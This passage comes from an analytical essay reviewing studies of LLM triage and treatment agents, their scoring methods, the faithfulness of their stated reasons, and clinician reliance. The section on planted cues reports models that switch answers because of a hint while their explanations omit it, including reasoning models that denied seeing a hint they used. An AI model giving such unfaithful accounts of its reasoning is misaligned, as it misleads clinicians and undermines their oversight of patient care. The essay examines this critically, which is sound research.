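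DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest, at 0.467, so its errors carried a little over half the penalty expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465. GPT-5 scored 0.258 in its slower reasoning mode and 0.176 in its fast mode. The paper gives two conflicting figures for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.467 and 0.402. All the models tended to overtriage compared with the physicians. They were less uniformly cautious when predicting who needed admission, and GPT-5's fast mode identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted.

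Nedos and colleagues used one fixed prompt that asked for an urgency level, a referral clinic and an admission decision all at once, and a more careful set-up might have produced better scores. A more serious problem is that the reference standard was the physicians' own decisions, so any disagreement counts as the model's error, even when the model is right and the physician wrong. Such a study can show that a model differs from physicians but not that it is better.

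### Scoring the agent and the clinicians alike

The company AnsibleHealth tried to get round this problem with an agent called Sentinel, which triages readings that patients take at home with blood pressure cuffs, pulse oximeters and scales. Kim, Kung and colleagues, who all work for or with the company, tested Sentinel on 500 past readings from 340 patients (*From Days to Minutes*, 2026). Most of the patients were elderly, and about a third had heart failure.

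Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, and has 21 tools for searching a patient's record. For every reading, it retrieves the patient's diagnoses, medicines, recent care and earlier vital signs, then decides what else to look up. It assigns the reading one of four levels: emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue.

A patient's record can change how urgent a reading appears. Most of the clinicians who reviewed a weight reading of 72.05 kg from an 87-year-old woman judged it not an issue. Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before, took diuretics, and had gained about 5 kg in roughly two days, which suggested fluid retention. It rated the reading urgent. Two physicians later re-examined the case, and one rated it urgent and the other an emergency.

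For the main comparison, three clinicians from a panel of six graded each reading, and the majority verdict became the reference standard. The researchers excluded 33 readings on which all three disagreed. Of the remaining 467, the majority classified 24 as emergencies. Sentinel identified 23 of these, a sensitivity of 96%, though with so few emergencies the true figure could be as low as 79%. Sentinel classified 56 readings as emergencies in total, so the majority agreed with fewer than half of them. It rated 38 readings as less urgent than the majority did, and 105 as more urgent.

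Kim and colleagues then compared Sentinel with each clinician separately. They scored each clinician against the other two people who had graded the same reading, if those two agreed, and scored Sentinel against the same pairs. On this measure, Sentinel caught 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians caught 24. Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent outperformed every clinician on the panel.

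However, the method is unfair to the clinicians, because it records only wrong answers for them when they disagree about an emergency. Suppose two of them call a reading an emergency and the third does not. The two who agree become the reference for the third, who is marked wrong. The other two get no credit, because each would have to be compared with a pair who disagree, and the method excludes such pairs.

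The published totals fit this exactly. They imply that the panel was unanimous on 8 of the 24 emergencies and split on 16. The unanimous readings give 24 correct answers, three for each, and the split readings give 16 wrong answers, one for each, so 24 of the 40 counted answers are correct. The 60% figure therefore reflects how often the panel was unanimous. Counting every clinician's grade on those 24 readings against the majority gives 56 correct out of 72, or 78%. That figure is too high rather than too low, because each clinician's own vote helped to form the majority. Sentinel's 96% is still higher, but the gap is much smaller than the paper reports.

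Some of the remaining gap may come from a difference in effort. The clinicians worked from a prepared summary and typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on a reading, depending on the reviewer, while Sentinel spent about 95 seconds searching the record. A clinic that has no one to do that search might reasonably value an agent that does it for 34 cents a reading.

The follow-up checks also favoured the agent. Two physicians re-graded the 17 readings that Sentinel had overtriaged most severely, and concluded that the panel had underrated the urgency of nearly all of them. But the physicians could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have swayed them. The researchers did not arrange a similar review of the 38 readings Sentinel had undertriaged, or check what happened to the patients afterwards.

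Consistency is separate from accuracy. When the researchers ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, it gave the same level every time for 83 of them. For the other 17, the level varied between runs, so the patient's priority depended partly on which run the clinic got.

### What AUC measures

Kim and colleagues also tested a conventional system that raises an alarm when a reading crosses a fixed limit. It caught 102 of the 104 readings that the majority considered urgent or an emergency, while Sentinel caught 92. But it also raised 148 false alarms, compared with Sentinel's 52, so neither system was better on both measures. Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare systems without choosing between misses and false alarms.

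A triage system may give each patient a risk score, with staff escalating those who score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed emergencies but increases false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold produces a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with an emergency scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an AUC of 0.5.

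Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of AI-assisted triage that predicted critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874. Given one patient who will deteriorate and one who will not, such a model ranks the first as higher risk about seven times in eight.

That sounds safe, but a department has to work at one threshold. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are emergencies, and suppose that the risk scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. A model with an AUC of 0.874 could then produce any of these results:

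| Threshold | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 3 | about 450 |
| Middle | 39 | 11 | about 190 |
| High | 25 | 25 | about 50 |

The AUC is the same in every row, so a hospital that knew only the AUC could not tell whether the model would miss 3 emergencies or 25. A higher AUC does not guarantee fewer misses either, because a system can rank patients better overall and still do worse in the part of the curve where a hospital operates. In four studies that Ashour and El-Banna examined, AI-assisted models had AUCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher than their comparators, but those differences alone do not show that the models missed fewer cases.

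AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk will deteriorate. Doubling every risk estimate would leave the AUC unchanged because the patients would still be ranked in the same order, but the number of escalations could rise sharply if the hospital kept the same cut-off. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies often reported calibration poorly and seldom tested models on outside data.

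The four pooled results also differ by more than chance, which explains only about 6% of the variation among them. A new study's AUC could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. The review covers AI triage models in general, not agents specifically. Sentinel assigns a level and gives no adjustable score, so it has only one point on the curve that AUC summarizes, and its performance at that point is what matters to patients.

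### When the evidence arrives in stages

In all these tests, the model received or could look up a record that someone had already compiled. A triage nurse has to produce that record by talking to the patient. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could assign an urgency level during the conversation.

The researchers started with 425 emergency department records, spread almost evenly across the five ESI levels, and used language models to turn each one into a conversation of about 20 turns between a nurse and a patient. Six models then triaged each case in two ways, from the complete record and from the conversation. They read the conversation in five instalments and assigned an ESI level after each. The first instalment was the opening four turns, in which the patient explains the chief complaint, or main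 reason for coming, and each later instalment added a quarter of the remaining turns.

These are the weighted kappas for four of the six models:

| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside Sentinel, did best on complete records, but its agreement fell by half when it worked from the conversation. None of the four models improved much with what the patient said after the opening. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning did not fix this, and it lowered Claude's score on the whole conversation to 0.29.

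To find out which turns mattered, the researchers deleted or moved parts of the conversation. Removing later turns changed almost nothing, but removing the chief complaint lowered agreement. Putting it back at the end recovered most of the loss. The models relied on the complaint wherever it appeared and made little use of the rest of the conversation. This is a serious weakness in triage. For example, the 28-year-old with a possible ectopic pregnancy complained of abdominal pain, but only her pulse and blood pressure moved her up to level 2.

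A model could ignore a warning sign because it didn't detect the sign or because it didn't act on it. Srirag and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to extract warning signs from the later turns. The two models jointly found an average of 3.8 per simulated level 1 conversation and 1.8 per level 5 conversation, so they could evidently find relevant information when asked to.

The researchers then measured how the evidence affected the probability that each model assigned to the true triage level. They used surprisal, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or −ln *p*. If a model gives a level 1 patient a 40% probability of being level 1, the surprisal is 0.92. If that probability falls to 10%, the surprisal rises to 2.30. If a model makes good use of each new answer, its surprisal should fall as the conversation goes on.

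Instead, average surprisal rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 from the first instalment to the last, depending on the model, so the typical probability that the models gave to the true level fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models extract the evidence but fail to integrate it.

The data support a slightly weaker conclusion. The researchers measured surprisal only in the four models whose weights are public, whereas the warning signs came from Claude and GPT-5.5. Rising surprisal could also mean that a model grew more confident in a wrong level it had settled on early, without taking the later evidence to mean the opposite of what it does. Unfounded confidence would still be a problem in an agent that decides when to ask a person for help.

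Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and could choose when to commit to a triage level. They tended to wait for later turns, and their kappas ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, which shows that the conversations contained enough information to triage the patients correctly. Most models committed a quarter to half of the way through the turns after the opening, and the best scored 0.295. All six models undertriaged level 1 patients at every stage. They agreed with one another more than with the true levels, so a vote among them would not have helped.

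Most of these conversations were artificial. The models did better on another 50 that two experienced emergency clinicians wrote by hand, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.63 at the end of the conversations. Extra turns still brought no significant improvement. The study has no clinician scores for this set, so the size of the gap between models and clinicians is uncertain.

Tests on completed records cannot detect this weakness. By the time a record is complete, a nurse has decided what to ask, measured the vital signs and written down the answers that seemed important. A model that reads the record benefits from that work. High scores on these tests are therefore much more relevant to an agent that checks a nurse's triage than to one that replaces the nurse.

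### Choosing what to find out

Srirag and colleagues gave their models a conversation led by someone else. An agent that chooses its own questions might do better, and a simulation at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School offers some support for this. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Body Interact, software that trains clinicians on virtual patients. The agent had to treat pneumonia, a stroke, heart failure and dangerously low blood sugar. It worked from screenshots, sounds and text, and the patient's condition changed while the agent waited for test results.

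The researchers describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent cannot see the patient's true condition, so it assigns probabilities to the possible conditions and updates them after each observation. At every step it can gather information, treat the patient, or stop and give a diagnosis. A test is worth ordering only if its possible results would improve treatment enough to justify the delay and expense. A heart ultrasound that takes 30 minutes is not worth ordering for a patient who may have a bleed pressing on the brain.

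The agent stabilised the virtual patients and took most of the same actions as an emergency physician who played the same cases. It matched or beat the results from more than 14,000 runs by medical students on case completion, speed and diagnostic accuracy. It ordered the most informative tests first, and its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. It talked to the patients less than the students and the physician did.

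This seems to be the opposite of what the triage conversations showed, but differences between the tasks may explain it. The Wharton agent could order a test to confirm a suspicion, while the triage models had to weigh scattered remarks and convert them into a level from 1 to 5. Four cases are also too few to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, and the premise is about practising clinicians, but this study included only one.

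### Planning treatment

Models have also scored well on written treatment problems. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases with questions about what to do next, and two physicians marked its answers against a scheme that 25 experts helped develop. Its median score was 86%. In an earlier study of the same cases, physicians using ordinary resources such as internet searches scored 34%. The size of this gap is partly a reason to question the marking, because a scheme that awards points for each item mentioned may favour a model that writes at length over a doctor who lists only what they would do.

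Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) was tested more realistically. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AMIE that talks with patients and plans their care over several visits. It uses Google's Gemini model, which can process long documents, to retrieve clinical guidelines and drug reference books and reason from them about the patient.

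The researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians across 100 multi-visit scenarios, using a virtual version of a standard medical school examination in which actors play the patients. Specialists assessed the management plans without knowing who had produced them. AMIE was non-inferior to the physicians, meaning the results ruled out its being worse by more than a preset margin. Its treatments and investigations were more precise, and its plans followed the guidelines more closely.

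Non-inferiority is the kind of result the first premise requires, and decisions spread over several visits resemble prescription renewals more than a single emergency diagnosis does. But the researchers designed the scenarios to reflect guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the *BMJ*, and AMIE consults guidelines. The comparison is therefore less informative about patients whom guidelines fit badly, such as someone whose several illnesses require conflicting treatments.

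Saab and colleagues also wrote a multiple-choice test on medicines, drawn from the US and UK drug reference books, and pharmacists checked the questions. AMIE and the physicians both did better when they could look things up, and AMIE outperformed the physicians on the harder questions. Knowledge of medicines would help an agent renew prescriptions, but the agent would also have to find the relevant facts, which a multiple-choice question supplies. The patients in the simulated consultations were actors, so the study could not measure the effects of treatment and relied on specialists' opinions instead.

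## Step-by-step justifications and whether they give the real reasons

Even an agent that matches doctors on average will be wrong about some patients, and a clinician who approves its recommendations has to work out which ones. The agent can help by giving a justification, meaning the findings, rules and inferences it offers in support of a recommendation. The clinician can use the justification to check the recommendation only if it is specific enough to verify. Even then, it may not show how the agent reached the recommendation, and tests on medical exam questions suggest that justifications often don't.

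### What a clinician needs to see

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, an explanation for clinicians should identify the supporting evidence, convey uncertainty, disclose relevant limitations and explain how the result bears on the immediate decision. A triage justification that met this standard would have six parts.

Suppose a 58-year-old man walks into an emergency department with pressure in the centre of his chest, and an agent recommends ESI level 2. A full justification might look like this:

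| Part | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Findings and their sources | Chest pressure for 40 minutes, with sweating (patient, 14:05). Type 2 diabetes (health record). Pulse 88, blood pressure 142/86, oxygen saturation 97% (monitor, 14:07). |
| Rule | ESI, second question: a patient in a high-risk situation is level 2. |
| Inference | Chest pressure with sweating in a 58-year-old with diabetes could be a heart attack, so he could deteriorate quickly. Normal vital signs do not rule this out. |
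| Alternatives rejected | Level 1: he does not need a lifesaving intervention now. Level 3: unsafe while a heart attack remains possible. |
| Uncertainty | He has not yet had an electrocardiogram (ECG). The record does not show whether he has had heart disease before. |
| What would change the decision | Level 1 if he collapses or his blood pressure falls sharply. One normal ECG would not lower the level. |

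A nurse could check most of this in a minute by asking about the sweating again and glancing at the monitor. If the man says he had just run from the car park, the nurse knows which step to reconsider. The sources matter because a pulse taken two minutes ago is more reliable than one copied from last year's discharge letter.

The agent could also have reached level 2 with this justification:

> The patient's symptoms may have a serious cardiac cause. Given the nature of these symptoms, his overall risk profile and established triage principles, prompt assessment is appropriate, and level 2 best fits the urgency of his condition.

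The justification contains no finding the nurse could confirm and no rule to look up, although it reads well and level 2 is still right. The same words would fit thousands of patients, and they would read just as well if the agent had opened the wrong patient's record.

The last row of the table requires a different ability from the other rows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes explaining the current answer by citing the facts behind it from knowing which realistic change would make another answer more appropriate. An agent could accurately report why the man is level 2 now and still be wrong about what a normal ECG would mean.

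### Free-text reasoning

The simplest way to get a justification is to ask an LLM to write one. An LLM produces one word or part of a word at a time, each based on all the text so far. If it writes out its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, becomes part of the text the answer is based on. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) says this technique has dramatically improved performance on complex reasoning tasks.

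A model bases its answer on the text before it, which includes the description of the patient as well as any reasoning the model has written. It can reach an answer from the description alone and write reasoning that doesn't affect that answer. If the answer comes first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it. Nothing in the process forces the model to apply the hospital's triage rules or to quote the record accurately.

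### Retrieving guidelines and past cases

Retrieval gives the model documents to reason from. Google's AMIE, for example, bases its treatment plans on guidelines. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) describe a system for emergency departments in Hong Kong, where they both work. Hong Kong's guidelines sort patients into five categories, with targets of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes for starting treatment.

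The system handles each patient in five steps:

1. An LLM, DeepSeek-V3, condenses the triage nurse's note into a short summary.
2. The LLM reads a list of guideline sections and picks up to two, favouring dangerous conditions and abnormal vital signs.
3. It predicts which specialty will treat the patient.
4. A search of 3,000 past visits to the same hospital finds similar patients in the same age group and specialty.
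5. The LLM proposes one category from the general definitions, one from the guideline sections and one from the past cases. It then settles on a final category and explains which source carried most weight.

For the man with chest pain, the guideline might indicate category 2, with its 10-minute target, while most similar past patients had gone into category 3. A nurse who saw that conflict would know where to check more carefully.

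Wong and Wong tested the system on 236 visits. Two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience set the correct category from the triage information alone, and a third settled their disagreements. The system matched the nurses' category in 80.2% of visits, compared with 54.2% for the same LLM without retrieval. With the categories grouped into three bands, the system overtriaged 30 patients and undertriaged three, compared with 68 and four without retrieval. The guideline sections helped most with critical patients, while the past cases helped most with the middle categories, where nurses also find it hardest to agree.

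Wong and Wong call the system's consistency comparable to that of experts, because its weighted kappa against the final categories was 0.902 and the two nurses' kappa against each other was 0.887. This comparison favors the system because the nurses helped set the final categories, so each would probably have agreed with those more closely than with the other nurse.

Retrieval makes a justification easier to check, since a nurse can open the cited section and see whether it applies. But retrieving a section doesn't prove that the model relied on it, and the model's account of which source mattered most is itself free text. A justification that cites similar past cases may also repeat an old mistake, because each case comes with the category a nurse chose at the time, and nobody rechecked those choices. Wong and Wong did not evaluate how interpretable the explanations were.

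### Executing a guideline question by question

In the Automated LLM-based Medical Triage System (ALLMTS), the LLM does not make the final decision. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *ALLMTS*. They built it at Vstorm, a Polish development partner of LaGrange Medical Software, which owns the guidelines the system uses. Nurses follow these guidelines when adults telephone out of hours. Each of the 314 guidelines covers a different complaint and lists questions under the possible outcomes, which range from calling an ambulance to care at home.

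ALLMTS starts from the note a nurse writes during the call:

1. The LLM extracts the caller's age, sex and main reason for calling.
2. A search compares the note with the titles of all 314 guidelines and keeps the 50 closest. The LLM chooses one of them.
3. The LLM answers every question in that guideline yes or no. One question asks whether the caller is vomiting and the vomit contains red blood or black material, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. Ordinary software splits such questions into parts and combines the answers by fixed logic.
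4. The software recommends the most urgent outcome that has a "yes" under it. Some questions redirect it to another guideline, and it then answers the questions there.

If the man with chest pain had phoned instead, the nurse would see the outcome, the guideline and the question that decided the outcome, and could compare that one answer with the note. The fixed rule also guarantees that the answers determined the outcome. But the LLM's choice of guideline and its answer to each question are still as opaque as any other LLM output. Still, a nurse can check a single yes or no much faster than a paragraph of reasoning.

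Janiszewski and colleagues tested ALLMTS on 566 invented scenarios from LaGrange's clinical content team. An LLM drafted them, nurse editors revised them and a panel of five triage nurses validated them. Every method in the comparison used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model:

| Method | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| LLM with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
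| LLM that reads the chosen guideline | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Giving the model the right guideline to read accounted for 43 of the 48 percentage points between the LLM alone and ALLMTS, and working through the guideline question by question added the other five. The LLM alone also had to guess at fine distinctions between one publisher's 14 outcomes. When it had to choose only among five broad levels of urgency, it was right 67% of the time.

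On a subset of 50 scenarios, ALLMTS scored 98% and the nurses on the validation panel 94.4%, a gap of fewer than two scenarios.

The larger problem, which Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test was circular. LaGrange's team wrote each scenario to trigger one question in one of its own guidelines, so every scenario contained the necessary detail. On two sets of cases written by other researchers, ALLMTS was right only 41% and 58% of the time. More than half of the errors in the first set were failures to give any answer, while most of those in the second were wrong answers.

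Clinical experts judged that these outside cases gave too little information to triage without asking a further question. ALLMTS cannot ask questions, and it treats any finding the note doesn't mention as absent. If the note on the man with chest pain didn't mention sweating, the system would record that he wasn't sweating. Real callers leave things out, but the 95% figure only measures how well ALLMTS follows its guidelines when the note is complete. Vstorm is developing a version that can mark a finding as unknown and then ask the caller or hand the case to a nurse.

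### Faithful, plausible and correct

A justification is faithful if it reports what determined the recommendation, plausible if it convinces the reader, and correct if its facts are true and support the recommendation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) credits Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg with the formal distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

A justification can have any one of these properties without the other two. Here are three that an agent might give for the man with chest pain:

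| Justification | What determined the level | Property |
|---|---|---|
| "Level 4, because he walked in unaided." | He walked in unaided. | Faithful only |
| "Level 4, because the pain began when he lifted a box." (He lifted nothing.) | A referral letter that reads "probably muscular" | Plausible only |
| "Level 2, because relief from an antacid does not rule out a heart attack." (He did take one, and it helped.) | A referral letter that reads "possibly cardiac" | Correct only |

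No nurse would accept the first. An inexperienced nurse might reject the third, believing that relief from an antacid points to indigestion. The second is the most dangerous, because a busy nurse would see no reason to look further.

Lay readers may be especially poor at telling plausible justifications from correct ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers from three commercial models. The physicians rated some models clearly better than others on accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally trustworthy. The groups were small, but patients who use an agent at home are in the same position as the laypeople.

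### Adding a cue that should not matter

Researchers can't tell from an LLM's output alone what determined it, so they change the input and see how the output changes. One test adds a cue that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a line in the chest-pain record stating that the answer is level 4. If the agent switches to level 4 and its stated reasons don't mention the line, they have left out what changed the decision.

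Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They steered models' answers with features that the explanations never mentioned, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues studied the same question in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that demonstrably used a hint in a question but denied seeing one.

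Afolabi and colleagues brought the test to medicine, with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They ran each question without a hint and then with a line giving a wrong option as the correct answer:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost none |
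| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost none |

All three are 2025 models, so newer ones may behave differently. The hint was also blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as coming from someone who knows the answer. That would excuse the wrong answers, but not failing to mention the hint. Claude mentioned the hint more often than the others but was no less likely to follow it, so a clinician would still have had to notice the mention and discount the answer.

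A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B, the models did not start to favour B. Afolabi and colleagues contrast this with Turpin's results and suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that these questions are easier. In either case, a model's resistance to one cue is weak evidence that it will resist others.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. The argument has some merit, because a justification can leave out one influence and report the rest accurately. But if the triage level would have been different without the omitted influence, that influence is the one a nurse most needs to know about. A triage record contains many potential hints, such as a receptionist's guess or the level from a previous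 visit.

### Removing or changing a finding

In the other test, an evaluator takes a finding that the model cited, deletes it from the record, and runs the model again. If the answer stays the same, the finding was not necessary for it.

By this measure, most of the reasons models cite have little effect on their answers. Afolabi and colleagues asked their models to support each step of reasoning with a quotation from the question, then blanked out the quoted text one step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on six other models with 150 exam questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and 23.3% of those concepts were necessary.

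These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a finding can influence a decision without being necessary to it. If sweating were deleted from the chest-pain record, the man should still be level 2 because of his chest pressure, age and diabetes. A nurse who honestly gave sweating as a reason would therefore fail the test. Each finding will seem to matter less when more evidence supports the same answer.

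This could also explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. Cited concepts were necessary 21% of the time when the model's answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. They take this as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and make up reasons afterwards. But the questions models get right tend to be easy, with several clues that support the same answer, so removing one should not change the answer.

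Some of the models also gave different answers when Bolla and colleagues repeated the same question, so an answer that changes after a deletion may have changed anyway. In their worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, they count three concepts as causal. Two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's own conclusions and do not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the deletion removed.

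Afolabi and colleagues also claim that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but accuracy in their own results fell by one to five percentage points. Deletions corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than they spoiled of the right ones. But the models had given far more right answers than wrong ones, so deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected.

A better test looks at the reasons as well as the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered a detail in exam questions, for example by turning "mild" into "severe", "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or a child into an elderly patient. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer usually remained defensible, so a model could reasonably stick to it. But reasoning that follows the evidence should at least register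 the change. For 11 models with public weights, the results were:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the altered detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one case, Xu and colleagues changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. The 72.9% figure barely changed when another LLM judged the reasoning by its meaning, which allows for the possibility that a model may take in a change without repeating the word.

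The bottom right cell is worse for patients, because it covers cases where the answer changed and the reasoning didn't mention the altered detail. The clinicians also reviewed 75 altered questions on which a model had changed its answer, and both judged the change harmful in ten. In one of these, the model reclassified a patient who appeared to have sepsis as non-urgent when the researchers changed the patient's demographic details.

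Xu and colleagues then cut the reasoning short, deleted steps or swapped key words, and had the models continue from the edited version. Across 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the typical effect on accuracy was about zero. They call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning may still help a reader check an answer. The 11 models in the table are also small by current standards, and Xu and colleagues could not run that part of the audit on the commercial models.

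The opposite failure occurs when a clinical finding influences the answer but is missing from the stated reasons. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Katie Matton and colleagues, measured how much removing each type of information changed a model's answers to medical questions, and compared that with how often the model's explanations cited it. For one Claude model, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest measured effect, but the explanations never mentioned it. New confusion is one of the signs that put a patient in ESI level 2, so a triage nurse would want to know if it had influenced a recommendation.

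Triage agents may also have the reverse problem. The models in Srirag and colleagues' simulated conversations relied on the chief complaint. An agent that does the same could list later evidence in its justification even though it based its rating on the complaint alone.

The clinical tests all used multiple-choice questions, and nobody has shown how the results carry over to an agent that writes a free-text assessment from a patient's record. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. It also cautions that if an answer changes after an edit, that does not by itself prove that the original explanation was faithful.

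### Whether validation matters more than explanation

One response to these results is to stop asking for explanations. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that the available explanation methods were unlikely to bring trust, transparency or less bias to decisions about individual patients. It recommended relying instead on rigorous validation, meaning thorough tests on patients the system has not seen before.

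They wrote before LLMs could produce fluent reasons, when a typical explanation was a heat map of the parts of a scan that had most influenced the model's result. A heat map can show that a model relied on one corner of a lung without showing what it detected there, so the doctor supplies a sensible reason. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call this "ersatz understanding". An LLM states a reason, so the doctor doesn't have to guess one, but the tests above suggest that the stated reason may be no more reliable than the doctor's guess.

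Another argument for validation comes from ordinary medical practice. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and statins without understanding how they help, because trials had shown that they do. It distinguishes the reasons why someone acted from the reasons that make the act right, and argues that patients need the second kind. On this view, a hospital should check how often an agent's triage levels are correct and leave its inner workings to engineers. Ghassemi does think explanations can help people audit systems and catch flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks.

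Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explainable AI against such criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. The strongest argument on their side is that a clinician treats one patient at a time. Suppose validation shows that a triage tool catches 45 of every 50 emergencies. That figure helps a hospital decide whether to buy the tool, but a nurse can't use it to tell whether the man with chest pain is one of the five it misses. The comparison with aspirin also supports this point, because a doctor who trusts the trials must still find out whether a particular patient has a bleeding ulcer. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* cites an argument by Bjerring and Busch that clinicians who cannot understand a recommendation cannot explain it to the patient, who then cannot make an informed choice.

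Much of the disagreement comes from treating reasons a clinician can check as the same thing as faithful reasons, meaning those that actually led to the agent's decision. If the nurse confirms the chest pressure, the sweating and the diabetes, and the ESI rule applies, level 2 is justified however the agent reached it. The justification doesn't have to be faithful to be useful in this way, but the nurse does have to check it. US regulation of decision support software also depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

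The faithfulness of an agent's stated reasons becomes important when the nurse cannot check its work. For example, an agent might report that it found nothing relevant in 400 pages of records, or a hospital might use its reasons to predict how it will treat the next patient. Free-text reasoning is currently weak evidence in both cases, so hospitals have to rely on validation instead.

A system that faithfully records how it reached its recommendations still needs validation. When ALLMTS gave wrong answers to the outside cases, its rule still tied each recommendation to a particular question and answer. That record could help someone find the cause of an error, but only a test on unfamiliar cases showed how often the system was wrong.

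## How clinicians respond to an agent's advice and reasons

A hospital can learn from validation how often an agent is wrong, but a clinician's review protects patients only if the clinician overrules the agent in the right cases. The 58-year-old man with chest pressure will wait with a possible heart attack if a nurse who had level 2 in mind accepts the agent's recommendation of level 4, or if a nurse who suspects indigestion changes the agent's level 2 to level 4.

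### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so a clinician can fail by relying too much or too little. The best-known cause of relying too much is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. This definition applies only when the clinician had contrary evidence available, so it doesn't cover errors that arise because the agent never asked a question.

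*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines deference as giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. Deference can be appropriate, depending on how good the recommendation is and what grounds the clinician has for accepting it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and searches again if it has not found enough. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

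In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | Physician followed CORA | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | 110 | 61 |
| CORA wrong, physician right | 17 | 31 |

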